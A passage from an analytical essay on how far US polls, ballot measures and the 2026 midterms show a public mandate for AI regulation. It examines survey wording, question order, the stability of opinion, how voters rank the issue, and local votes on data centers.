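Philip Converse, another political scientist, called such answers non-attitudes. He studied a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, including one on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people switched sides between interviews, but the overall result hardly changed. If they had been changing their minds gradually, their answers would have differed more over four years than over two, but the differences were no larger. Converse concluded that a minority had firm views on the question and everyone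 else answered more or less at random. Christopher Achen later argued that vague questions caused much of this instability, and that people had more definite views than Converse thought.

John Zaller gave a different explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people pick up arguments from the news and from conversation, keep those that fit their general outlook, and answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind first. A nurse, for example, may have read that AI finds tumours early and also that it could take her daughter's job. She has real views about AI but no fixed position, so whether she sounds hopeful or worried depends on which point she thinks of. The wording of the question can easily determine that.

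Random answers alone cannot explain the AI polls. People who answer at random split about evenly, which pulls a result towards 50%, but the AI Policy Institute found 78% support for safety standards. Uninformed people would produce a majority that large only if something pushed most of them in the same direction, such as a slanted question or a shared worry.

Opinion on regulating AI has been steady, even though many people know little about AI and might be easy to sway. When the Future of Life Institute tested voters on what AI could already do, only 24% got at least 12 of 16 answers right. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys about four months apart; 1,241 people took part in both. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in February and March and 68% in June and July, a difference well within the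 margin of error. Over the same period, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, so the surveys could detect a change of opinion.

Total support can stay steady while people swap sides in equal numbers, as Converse's respondents did. For several questions, Annenberg measured the correlation between people's earlier and later answers, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. It was 0.64 for the expected effect of AI on the country and 0.55 for data centers. Most of Converse's policy questions scored between about 0.3 and 0.5, but he used a different statistic and waited two years between interviews, so the comparison is rough. Opinions about AI seem firmer than those Converse measured, but many people still changed their answers within four months. Annenberg did not publish a correlation for the question about regulation.

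### Agreement and question order

Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. According to the polling company YouGov, it is strongest among people who know little about a topic or have no firm view of it. YouGov measured the effect in Britain by randomly giving people different versions of a question about the government's help for the people of Ukraine. When asked whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough, 22% agreed, or 24% if the question also mentioned disagreeing. When people could choose between "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", 17% chose "too little".

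Adding a reason to one side of the question had a much larger effect. Asked neutrally, 20% of Britons wanted to leave the European Convention on Human Rights, but 38% agreed with a statement that the country should leave to control its borders better. Support for staying rose from 48% to 61% when the statement gave a reason to stay. YouGov chose the convention because few people have strong views about it, which is also true of AI regulation.

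These experiments are a good reason to discount the AI Policy Institute's highest figures, which come from its three agree-or-disagree statements. The statement on loss of control also included a reason for Congress to act. If the wording added 18 points, as it did in YouGov's most extreme case, true support would be about 66% rather than 84%. That is almost the same as the 65% who preferred required review to voluntary review when the institute offered voters both options.

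Americans do not agree with every alarming claim about AI, however. In a YouGov poll for *The Economist* at the end of May 2026, only 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on earth will die, while 50% disagreed. Adding arguments to a question also does not always change the level of support. When YouGov asked Americans in April 2023 about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, support was 58% when the question contained no arguments, 61% when it gave the supporters' case, and 60% when it gave both sides. This was a direct test on AI, but it was done before most people had much experience of the technology.

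The order of questions also affects the answers. In a 1948 American experiment, 36% of respondents would let communist reporters work in the United States, compared with 73% of those first asked whether American reporters should be able to work in the Soviet Union. As *Effect of Contextual Information on Survey Response* (2023) notes, research has repeatedly found that people shift their opinions in the direction of the context they are given. A survey that opens with questions about the dangers of AI will therefore probably find more support for regulation than one that opens with questions about medicine.

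### Whether AI is moving too fast

Several pollsters asked Americans in 2026 whether AI was advancing too fast, and the share who said so ranged from half to 71%.

| Survey | Fielded in 2026 | Respondents | Too fast | Don't know or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | early in the year | US adults | 57% | 15% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 1,549 adult citizens | 71% | no such option |
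| The Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% | 12% |
| Gold (Semafor) | September | 1,502 registered voters | about 50% | |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% | few |

The highest figure comes from The Economist/YouGov (2026), which asked "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" Respondents could answer that it was too fast, right or too slow, but had no "don't know" option. Three weeks later, The Economist/YouGov asked whether AI was advancing "too quickly or too slowly" and added that option, which 12% chose. In this second poll, 65% said "too quickly", a drop slightly larger than sampling error is likely to produce.

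Opinion probably did not change in those three weeks. Among people who gave a definite answer, 74% said "too quickly" in the later poll, compared with 71% in the earlier one. The simplest explanation is that the first poll made undecided people choose, and most of them chose "too fast". Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) supports this. When a question worded almost exactly like YouGov's first one included a "not sure" option, 57% said "too fast", or 67% of those who gave a definite answer.

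AP-NORC asked specifically about AI in the United States, and 8% said it was developing too slowly, compared with 1% or 2% in the other polls where that figure is available. Mentioning the country may have reminded some people of competition with China. AP-NORC also used random sampling, which is rare in this field. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed AI surveys from 2014 to 2023 and found that only 18% used this kind of sampling, while 43% recruited people online without trying to match them to the population.

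In the poll with the lowest figure, half of voters said AI was moving too fast. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, reported that the poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's RAISE Act. His group had good reason to want a high figure. AP-NORC's survey took place in the same month, so changing events are unlikely to explain the 14-point gap between the two, and sampling error cannot explain it either. Differences in the questions or in who answered them are more likely causes.

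Of the five polls, every one that reports both figures found "too fast" far more common than "too slowly". A politician could safely say that many more Americans want AI to slow down than to speed up, but would have less support for saying that seven in ten, or two-thirds, want it to slow down.

General feelings about AI are less stable than views about its pace. When Blue Rose Research asked one group about the long-term impact of AI on society as a whole, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. On a question about the "future development" of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* offers a plausible reason for such differences. Most people think of AI as something they use in daily life and like it, but those who think about its effects on society are much more sceptical. The word "society" may have changed what Blue Rose's respondents had in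 mind.

Polls also differ on how many people support regulation when told it could slow AI development. Quinnipiac and Gallup both found at least 80% in favour of safety standards or rules even if development slowed. But Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) describes an advocacy group's poll in which just 57% of voters wanted more government oversight of AI companies even if progress slowed. Demand Progress favours such oversight, so it had no reason to word the question against it. The word "government" may explain part of the gap, since standards appeal to people who distrust the officials who would enforce them. In the same poll, 79% wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before release.

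### What people are choosing between

Support for a policy can change a lot between questions even when people's preferences are settled. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails. Someone who prefers guardrails to a ban, and a ban to no rules, should support the ban only when the alternative has no guardrails. The drop does show that 57% support for a ban does not mean 57% of people prefer a ban to every alternative.

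The institute reads too much into one of these results. It says that majorities of Democrats (72%) and Republicans (76%) "accept" a local data center with guardrails. But these figures match a question that offered only a data center with guardrails, one without rules, or "not sure", leaving no option for people who wanted no data center at all. When voters could also choose a ban, only 47% chose the data center with guardrails.

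Support for data centers can also depend heavily on how a poll describes them. In early May 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) told voters that data centers power the high-speed internet people use for remote work, education, telehealth and streaming. When it then asked about building one in their community, 49% were in favour and 40% opposed. Less than four weeks later, The Economist/YouGov asked about the same thing but described data centers only as large facilities for storing and transmitting data, and 24% were in favour and 60% opposed. The samples differed a little, but not enough to explain a 25-point gap in support. Many people evidently had not decided what a data center was for.

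The same caution applies to proposals to stop AI development. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong support for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Three months earlier, only 21% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute had preferred a temporary ban to mandatory standards. The proposals differ, but support was probably lower in the institute's poll mainly because it offered voters a milder way to make AI safer. The 68% is therefore poor evidence of a public mandate for Congress to halt AI.

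### When support meets a campaign

A law that threatens large companies will face organised opposition, and opponents of AI regulation have already shown which arguments they would use. In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which required safety measures from developers of the largest AI models and allowed the state to sue them over catastrophic harm. The AI Policy Institute polled Californians on the bill, telling them that it would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Respondents supported it by 59% to 20% in July and by 70% to 13% in late August.

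The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it very differently in its poll question. It told respondents that SB 1047 would create a new state agency to determine how companies could develop AI models. It also told them that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not carry out orders from state bureaucrats, and that some people expected companies and jobs to leave California. After reading this, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

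Neither wording was neutral. The institute mentioned no costs. The Chamber's wording was worse because it was also misleading. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which rules out most small start-ups. But a real campaign would include claims like the Chamber's, and voters would not always hear a correction. The Chamber's result is therefore a reasonable guess at how Californians might have reacted to an effective campaign against the bill. Even with that wording, more than a quarter supported the bill and less than half opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

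Proposals that poll well can get much less support on the ballot, after voters have heard from both sides for months and have to decide. In 2016, Maine and Nevada voted on requiring background checks for most private gun sales. National polls regularly found that more than 80% of Americans supported such checks. In Maine, a September poll put support for the measure itself at 61%, but only 48% voted for it. The Nevada measure had also led in the polls, but it passed by only about 10,000 votes out of 1.1 million. Supporters outspent opponents in both states, so campaign spending alone cannot explain these results.

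Opponents could argue about details, such as whether a hunter would need a background check to lend a rifle to a friend, without persuading anyone that dangerous buyers should have guns. AI companies could likewise concede that AI should be safe but attack a bill's definitions, costs or choice of regulator. Nevada's measure passed, but a detail kept it from having any practical effect until the state legislature replaced it in 2019. The measure required sellers to use checks run by the FBI, and the FBI refused to carry them out.

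In other ways, gun sales are a poor model for AI. Many gun owners think of their guns as part of who they are, have an organisation to speak for them and choose candidates based on gun policy. Few people feel that way about the right to release an untested AI model. Background checks have also done better elsewhere, winning about 59% of the vote in Washington State in 2014.

The closest precedent is probably California's Proposition 37, a 2012 measure to require labels on genetically modified food. Like AI regulation, it concerned an unfamiliar technology that most people rarely thought about, and large companies opposed it. In September, voters supported it by 61% to 25%. Opponents then spent about $46 million, roughly five times as much as supporters, with most of the money coming from food and agricultural companies. They argued in advertisements that labels would raise grocery bills and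 that the measure contained arbitrary exemptions. By late October, support had fallen to 44%, and the measure lost by 51% to 49%.

The comparison with Proposition 37 isn't perfect either. Shoppers could imagine paying more for groceries, whereas the cost of testing a frontier model would fall first on a handful of companies. Voters who are unsure about a ballot measure also tend to vote no to keep things as they are. Congress would decide on an AI law, and its members can amend a bill to meet an objection, which ballot campaigners usually can't do. A loss of 12 points, like the one between the September poll and the vote on Proposition 37, would still leave the AI Policy Institute's 71% for safety testing at 59%. But support for background checks was more than 30 points lower in the Maine vote than in national polls, and a drop that large would erase almost any majority in the AI polls.

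So far, paid campaigns about AI have mostly concerned candidates. Before Bores's 2026 congressional primary, supporters and opponents of AI regulation both bought advertisements. According to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*, each side had a poll showing that its spending was working, and the two polls' results differed starkly. Bores lost, but voters were choosing a candidate for Congress, so his defeat is weak evidence of whether they would have rejected the rules he supported.

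### Opinion after hearing both sides

A survey can imitate a campaign by presenting arguments before it asks for a decision. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, did this with 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. It explained a proposal to make new AI programs pass a test before anyone could use them for important decisions. Respondents then read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in turn, and rated each one. Experts from both sides had checked that the briefing was fair and that the arguments were the strongest available.

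A majority of respondents found each argument convincing, even though some of the arguments contradicted each other. Between 77% and 84% found each of the supporters' arguments convincing, compared with between 59% and 69% for each of the opponents'. The most successful argument against the tests was that the tests would let federal bureaucrats insert their own political bias into AI. These results fit well with Zaller's theory that most people can see the force of several considerations on each side, and that their answer depends on which considerations weigh most at the time.

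After all this, 79% favoured the tests and 20% opposed them. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 81% were in favour in a similar survey in March 2024. Support barely moved between the surveys, even though AI became far more capable and more widely used and the new administration came out against regulation. That stability is hard to explain if respondents had no real opinion. But they seem less enthusiastic than the 79% suggests. When asked to rate the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated it above 5.

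The program did not ask a comparison group the same survey question without the arguments, so it is unclear how much the arguments changed people's minds. The survey's introduction also compared the tests to those for new drugs before respondents had read any argument, which probably helped the proposal. Finally, the survey gave both sides equal space, but companies with large advertising budgets would not give their opponents equal space in a public campaign.

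A more important limit is that the tests would cover AI that helps decide who gets a loan, a job or food stamps. They would look for legal violations, bias and poor security, but not for the ability to design a bioweapon or escape human control. The survey question closest to catastrophic risk was about a proposed treaty to ban weapons that use AI to fire without human control. After hearing the arguments, 74% supported it, down from 81% in 2024. Informed support for AI regulation is thus strong where people can easily picture the harm. It may be just as strong for frontier models, but the Maryland survey does not show that.

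At a Harvard University event on human extinction from AI in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

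The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Their average estimate rose by 12 points, and their confidence in their answers increased more than any other group's. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

The results can't be generalized to the public, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and one of the researchers was trying to persuade them. But they suggest that newcomers' views may be easy to change. If an hour with one speaker can move people this much, an hour with a good speaker on the other side might move them back. The survey measured belief in the danger, though, and people could change their estimates of it without changing their minds about regulation. Before the talk, 93% already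 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did.

Discussion among ordinary citizens would be a better test than a talk or an online survey. In a deliberative poll, randomly chosen people answer a questionnaire, read a balanced briefing, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer again. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller, meets for longer and writes recommendations. These methods can change opinions a great deal. At America in One Room, a deliberative poll of about 500 voters in 2019, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from about two-thirds to about one-third.

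Organisers have used such methods on AI, but for other questions. In 2024, a panel of 60 randomly chosen Belgians spent three weekends discussing the European Union's approach to AI in general. In 2025, Stanford University and several technology companies set up a forum on how AI agents should behave. A deliberative poll on an actual bill, with AI companies making the case against it, would be much better evidence of a mandate than another survey showing 80% support for safety.

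### Firm on direction, loose on detail

There is strong evidence that Americans want AI companies to face more rules. It comes from random samples and online panels, from neutral pollsters and advocates, and from people who had just read five arguments against regulation. Competition with China, probably the opponents' best argument, does not seem to reverse this support. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose careful development. The Chamber of Commerce got a different answer about SB 1047, but only by describing the bill misleadingly.

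The parties are also not deeply divided, although the size of the gap depends on the question. In the Maryland survey, slightly more Republicans (84%) than Democrats (81%) favoured testing. Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Answering that question partly means judging a Republican administration, which may explain much of the difference. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, start from the observation that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies.

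Agreement between Republican and Democratic voters could be less durable than it looks. Zaller argued that people take many of their opinions from politicians they trust, and divide when those politicians do. Until recently, neither party had a clear position on AI for its voters to copy. If Democrats in Congress now make AI regulation their cause and President Trump campaigns against it, some Republican voters will probably follow him.

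Opinions are much weaker on how to regulate, which a law has to settle. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, a third of respondents were not sure, while 1% were not sure whether the government had done too little. Support for a ban depends on whether people can choose standards instead, and support for oversight seems to fall when the question mentions the government.

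The polls therefore show a settled preference for regulation, but it is mostly unproven that the public has one for any particular law. Polls that describe a measure in a sentence or two cannot show that support for it would survive a campaign, so the results can be read as permission to act but not as an instruction.

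## Support from people who rank other issues higher

Most Americans want AI regulation, but few treat it as urgent. Hardly anyone names AI when pollsters ask which issue matters most, and this was still true in October 2026, late in a campaign full of advertisements about AI and data centers. Low priority is a good reason to reject safety policies that would displace things people value more, but a poor reason to reject policies that would displace little. The argument that a mandate requires strong feeling, and that poll majorities for safety standards therefore authorise nothing, goes too far.

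### Approval, worry and rank

Polls about AI measure several attitudes that people often confuse. Someone can support a rule, such as mandatory testing, without worrying much about the threat it addresses, or can worry about the threat and still rank other issues higher. Most people approve of inspecting restaurant kitchens, for example, but they seldom worry about food poisoning and almost never mention it when a pollster asks what the government should work on.

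Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, found a similar pattern for AI in a survey of 2,444 American adults in April 2023. About 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. But 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. When respondents were asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

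A YouGov poll from the same month found 46% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" could mean that people thought extinction was probable, thought it would be terrible, or felt anxious about it. Its own question, about daily worry, was less ambiguous. It found no robust link between worrying about AI and wanting a federal agency to regulate it, which suggests that many people supported regulation as a routine precaution, like kitchen inspections.

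The gap between believing in the risk and ranking it highly was even wider in the poll that Jain describes, which the magazine The Argument conducted among 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. The voters who thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two made up 25% of all voters, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

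The same figures show that this belief had little effect on people's priorities. Only about 2% of all voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two issues, which is about 7% of those who expected extinction. Another 4% of all voters ranked AI that highly without expecting extinction, which is about 5% of the remaining 73%. Rounding could account for the whole difference between 7% and 5%. Most of the voters who ranked AI highly were apparently thinking about something other than extinction.

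The Argument's headline unfairly says that these voters "don't care". Respondents could choose only two issues, so a voter who ranked AI third looked the same as one who never thought about it. The question also gave no date for "likely". When Rethink Priorities gave people dates, 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. Someone who expects disaster in 2070 can reasonably worry about this year's rent first. Still, someone convinced that AI would probably kill her children would be unlikely to rank it below two other issues, so many of the 27% must hold the belief only weakly.

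Some pollsters let respondents name issues in their own words, because a list can prompt answers they would not have thought of themselves. For AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a brief on the public's priorities for the coming year, 1,146 adults named up to five problems for the government to work on. Immigration came first with 44%, followed by the economy in general (22%) and health care reform (21%). AI was not among the ten most common answers, the tenth of which was taxes (13%). This method can miss people who care about AI because of how it might affect another issue. A man who fears that a chatbot will replace him may answer "jobs", and 14% of respondents gave an answer about jobs or unemployment.

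That survey took place in December 2025, before most of the backlash against data centers. By October 2026, AI ranked only slightly higher among voters' concerns. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena University poll in which less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue in deciding their vote. The two together tied for 19th place, while the economy came first with 22%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem.

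### Whether a low rank cancels a mandate

One argument against counting low-ranked support is that officials can act on only a few issues. Congress passes few major laws in a year, and some constituents would be puzzled if a senator said they had instructed her to spend the spring on their 19th most important issue. She also risks little by ignoring AI, because people who rarely think about it are unlikely to vote her out over it. On this view, officials have no mandate on AI because voters have not sent them a message about it.

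An issue's rank measures how urgent people consider it compared with other issues, not whether they consent to a policy on it. Hashim and colleagues report that AI ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in a New York Times/Siena poll of battleground states, although less than 1% of voters named AI. Crime's lower rank doesn't mean those voters had stopped authorising the police to investigate burglaries. Successful policy can also lower an issue's rank. Few people list plane crashes among the nation's problems, largely because safety rules have made crashes rare.

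An issue can move up and down the public's list of priorities while opinion on it stays the same. In AP-NORC's surveys, 2% of Americans named abortion or women's rights as a priority in 2020, 16% did in December 2024, after the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*, and 4% did a year later. Throughout those years, the Pew Research Center found that about six in ten Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases. If low rank cancelled a mandate, abortion rights would have had one in 2024 and lost it in 2025, even though the public hadn't changed its mind.

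An issue's low rank among voters' priorities helps explain why majorities often fail to get what they want on it. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that companies usually win disputes over regulation when the public isn't paying attention, because lawmakers then rely on the companies' lobbyists and expertise. If he is right, it would be a mistake to treat the public's inattention as consent to the policy companies prefer.

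If officials needed the public to rank AI near the top before they could act, they might get their mandate only after the catastrophe the policy was meant to prevent. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe* would hurt Republicans until it happened. In the same discussion, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make AI a leading issue and worried that the answer was a crisis. The danger of acting too late is a good objection to requiring high rank, but it is not evidence that the public supports any particular policy, because someone campaigning against an imaginary danger could raise the same objection.

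The low rank people give AI safety contradicts the claim that the public wants it put first, but barely weakens the case that the public permits Congress to act. Whether it weakens the case that the public is instructing Congress to act is less clear, because that depends on whether people who rank other issues higher would mind if Congress did nothing. Some of them might mind a good deal, since more than half of Verasight's respondents "strongly" supported independent review. But respondents give up nothing by choosing "strongly", and no survey has tested what people who rank other issues higher would give up for review.

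### A mild majority and an intense minority

Counting supporters can give a bad result when the majority cares little and the minority cares a great deal. Suppose 60 villagers slightly prefer a road that runs past the church, and the other 40 would lose their homes to it. A vote would approve the road, though most people would call that unjust. Dahl discussed this problem of intensity in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). He thought the only dependable way to compare how strongly different people feel was to infer it from their behaviour, and he doubted that any constitutional rule could solve the problem.

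AI regulation looks at first like a case of this kind. Most voters favour it mildly, while the people who build and finance AI models have a lot of money at stake. In the 2026 campaign, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours light regulation. Super PACs are groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) also lists the president of OpenAI and his wife among the network's biggest donors.

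The comparison with the village road is weak, however, because a testing law might delay a company's product and reduce its profits but would not take away anyone's home. Dahl's problem is most serious when a majority threatens a minority's basic interests, such as its religion or liberty. A company that waits three months for an evaluator's report has a legitimate complaint about cost, which Congress can weigh, but no special claim to override most of the electorate.

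There is also an intense minority in favour of regulation. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that super PACs that wanted tighter control of AI or of the industry spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million from the industry's side. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, the largest network in favour of stronger safeguards, told critics that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even if they are few. Spending is a poor measure of intensity because it depends on wealth as much as on feeling, and Public First's largest known backer is itself an AI company, Anthropic. But these figures suggest that opponents of regulation are not the only people who care about it.

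Giving more weight to intense preferences could also produce results that few defenders of the AI industry would accept. A person who is certain that AI will soon kill everyone has about as intense a preference as anyone could have, so her vote should outweigh those of many people who are mildly annoyed by delays. It is safer to let intense minorities campaign, as both sides did in 2026, and to protect their basic rights than to give their preferences extra weight in deciding what the public has authorised.

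### When rank matters

The less a policy costs, the less its rank among voters' priorities matters. Suppose a government can spend $1,000 per household on new programmes. Four in five voters approve of lower medical bills, cheaper housing and AI safety, and rank them in that order. The medical programme costs $500 and the housing programme $400, which leaves $100 for AI safety even though it ranks last.

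An inspectorate to test frontier models would cost $5 per household. The government could pay for it from the $100 left after the medical and housing programmes, so voters would give up nothing they rank higher. A more ambitious AI programme would cost $300, and the government would have to cut the medical or housing programme to pay for it. Approval is 80% and AI safety ranks third in both cases, but only the ambitious programme requires the public to treat AI as a priority.

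Most real proposals for AI safety spending are closer to the inspectorate. Shulman and Thornley would spend at most $10 billion on AI over ten years, which is about $8 a year for each American household. Voters might not notice that amount even if they thought it was wasted.

But causes other than AI safety are cheap too. With $100 left, the government could afford twenty programmes at $5 each. If campaigners proposed fifty, it would have to choose among them, and rank would matter again. Low cost is therefore a good argument for a rule only when the rule does better than other cheap rules, for example by saving more lives for the same money.

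AI policy can also conflict with other priorities outside the federal budget. A halt to frontier AI development would cost the Treasury little at first, but it could delay medicines and reduce incomes, harming health care and the economy, which Americans rank far above AI. Any such losses from a testing law would be smaller. The low priority Americans give AI is therefore a much stronger objection to a long halt than to testing, even if both have majority support.

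Supporters of a bill also need better evidence that voters want Congress to spend time on it when it would take more of that time. A testing bill with sponsors in both parties might need a few weeks of committee work and a day or two of debate. If the president vetoed it and its supporters spent months seeking the votes to override him, the bill could crowd out work on medical costs.

### How much AI mattered in the midterms

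The November 2026 midterms seemed to give supporters of AI regulation that evidence. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Gage reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also puts the share above half. The two networks have shared an exit poll at past elections, so both figures probably come from the same poll.

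The exit poll's 56% is consistent with the much lower figures in the October polls because the questions were different. In the exit poll, voters could call any number of factors "major", so someone who voted mainly on grocery prices could add corruption, health care and data centers. In the October polls, they had to choose one issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites one by NBC in which just 3% of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. AI and data centers were on many voters' minds, but very few ranked them first.

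CBS News reports that data centers were not the most crucial issue for voters, and a separate CBS News analysis (2026) attributes the losses of President Trump's party to economic issues. Sources also describe the exit poll question differently. Gage says the 56% figure is for "AI and data centers", while Reason says the question was about "AI data centers", which would mean voters were judging the buildings. Under Gage's description, voters who cared only about their electricity bills gave the same answer as voters who feared losing control of AI.

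Some writers nevertheless saw a sweeping message in the election results. Koebler (2026), in *'There Is One Fight'*, called the election a "wholesale rejection of Silicon Valley's worldview". Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, counted data centers, AI and "tech oligarchs" among its biggest losers. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* claimed more modestly that the Democrats won at least partly because voters were anxious about AI and technology. Before the vote, Representative Casar said Democrats would summon the heads of AI companies to Congress if they won the House. That wouldn't require a mandate, because the party that controls the House also controls its committees.

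Candidates talked about AI during the campaign. Merchant quotes an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races had run advertisements against technology companies or data centers. Most of the messages that Hashim and colleagues describe were about tax breaks and costs, but one advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. So a few voters heard the case for catastrophic-risk policy.

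Showing that the messages changed votes is much harder. Reason reports that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats less to campaign on. Campaigns may also have used these advertisements in seats that were already harder to win.

Public First supported candidates in both parties who favoured stronger safeguards, so its spending offers a rough test. If many voters had chosen candidates for their position on AI safety, the Republicans it supported should have done nearly as well as the Democrats. All four Democrats Gage lists won, while four of the five Republicans lost. These are few races, and voters may not have known where the candidates stood, but the results are consistent with most people voting for or against a party. Gage gives a similar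 warning about groups that spent against the industry's allies. All eleven of their targets lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

Hashim (2026) gives the most convincing interpretation in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. He thinks that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation became much more likely anyway, because Democrats have less need to compromise, Republicans have less reason to obey the president, and the industry's super PACs look less frightening. None of these reasons depends on voters having asked for such legislation. He expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act within months, with mandatory tests and government approval for the most powerful models.

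Huddleston and Gardner (2026), in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, likewise distinguish AI's part in voters' decisions from the effect of the results on policy debates. People who claim a mandate often treat the two as the same. The election gives only weak evidence of what voters want on AI. That doesn't count against voting for a good AI law, but it is a reason not to tell opponents that the people have already decided.

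Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggest that AI affected the election through other issues, including the economy, corruption and a sense that the government serves the wealthy. This could explain why AI was a major factor for most voters but the main issue for almost none. If so, Democrats would have good reason to think that voters want AI companies held to account. But it would not show that voters also want protection against a rogue model, since fear of one has little to do with corruption or the price of electricity.

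### What voters rejected when they rejected data centers

The ballot measures avoid one weakness of the national result, because voters decided on a particular issue in each one. Gage counts 41 local measures on data centers in ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio, and reports that voters went against the industry in 40. Reason instead counts two industry wins out of 41, and Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes a later Fortune count of one win out of 45.

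These votes are good evidence that many Americans don't want to live near an AI data center. The towns may not be typical, because people there had organised to put the measures on the ballot. But in a Gallup survey from May, cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community.

Local votes on data centers are weak evidence of public concern about losing control of AI, because people have many other reasons to object to a data center, including higher electricity prices. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that residents of Harwood, the one town on Gage's list where the industry won, had worried about noise, water, air quality, electricity bills, traffic and the loss of the town's character. All of these complaints would also apply to a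 data center that wasn't used for AI.

A local ban would also be an odd way to guard against losing control of AI. If one town refuses a data center, the company can build it in another, and a model trained there that escaped human control would be just as dangerous. A voter with this fear might still support a local ban in the hope that enough bans would slow AI development. There is some basis for that hope, as Hashim quotes a warning from Goldman Sachs that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity. But most people who vote for bans probably do so for other reasons, so slower AI development would be a side effect.

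Harwood's own vote shows how little a result can reveal. The measure would have required an independent professional review, at least one public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large development. This process is quite similar in form to testing an AI model before release, and residents rejected the measure by 325 votes to 105. That result doesn't show that they oppose independent tests of AI. The measure would not have affected the large data center that the city had already cleared the way for, and the mayor, who opposed the measure, disputed that it was a simple referendum on data centers. The same caution applies to the 40 votes that went the other way.

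Opposition to data centers often did not decide how people voted for Congress either. CBS News found that most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. For those Republicans, at least, the issue mattered less than their other reasons for supporting their party.

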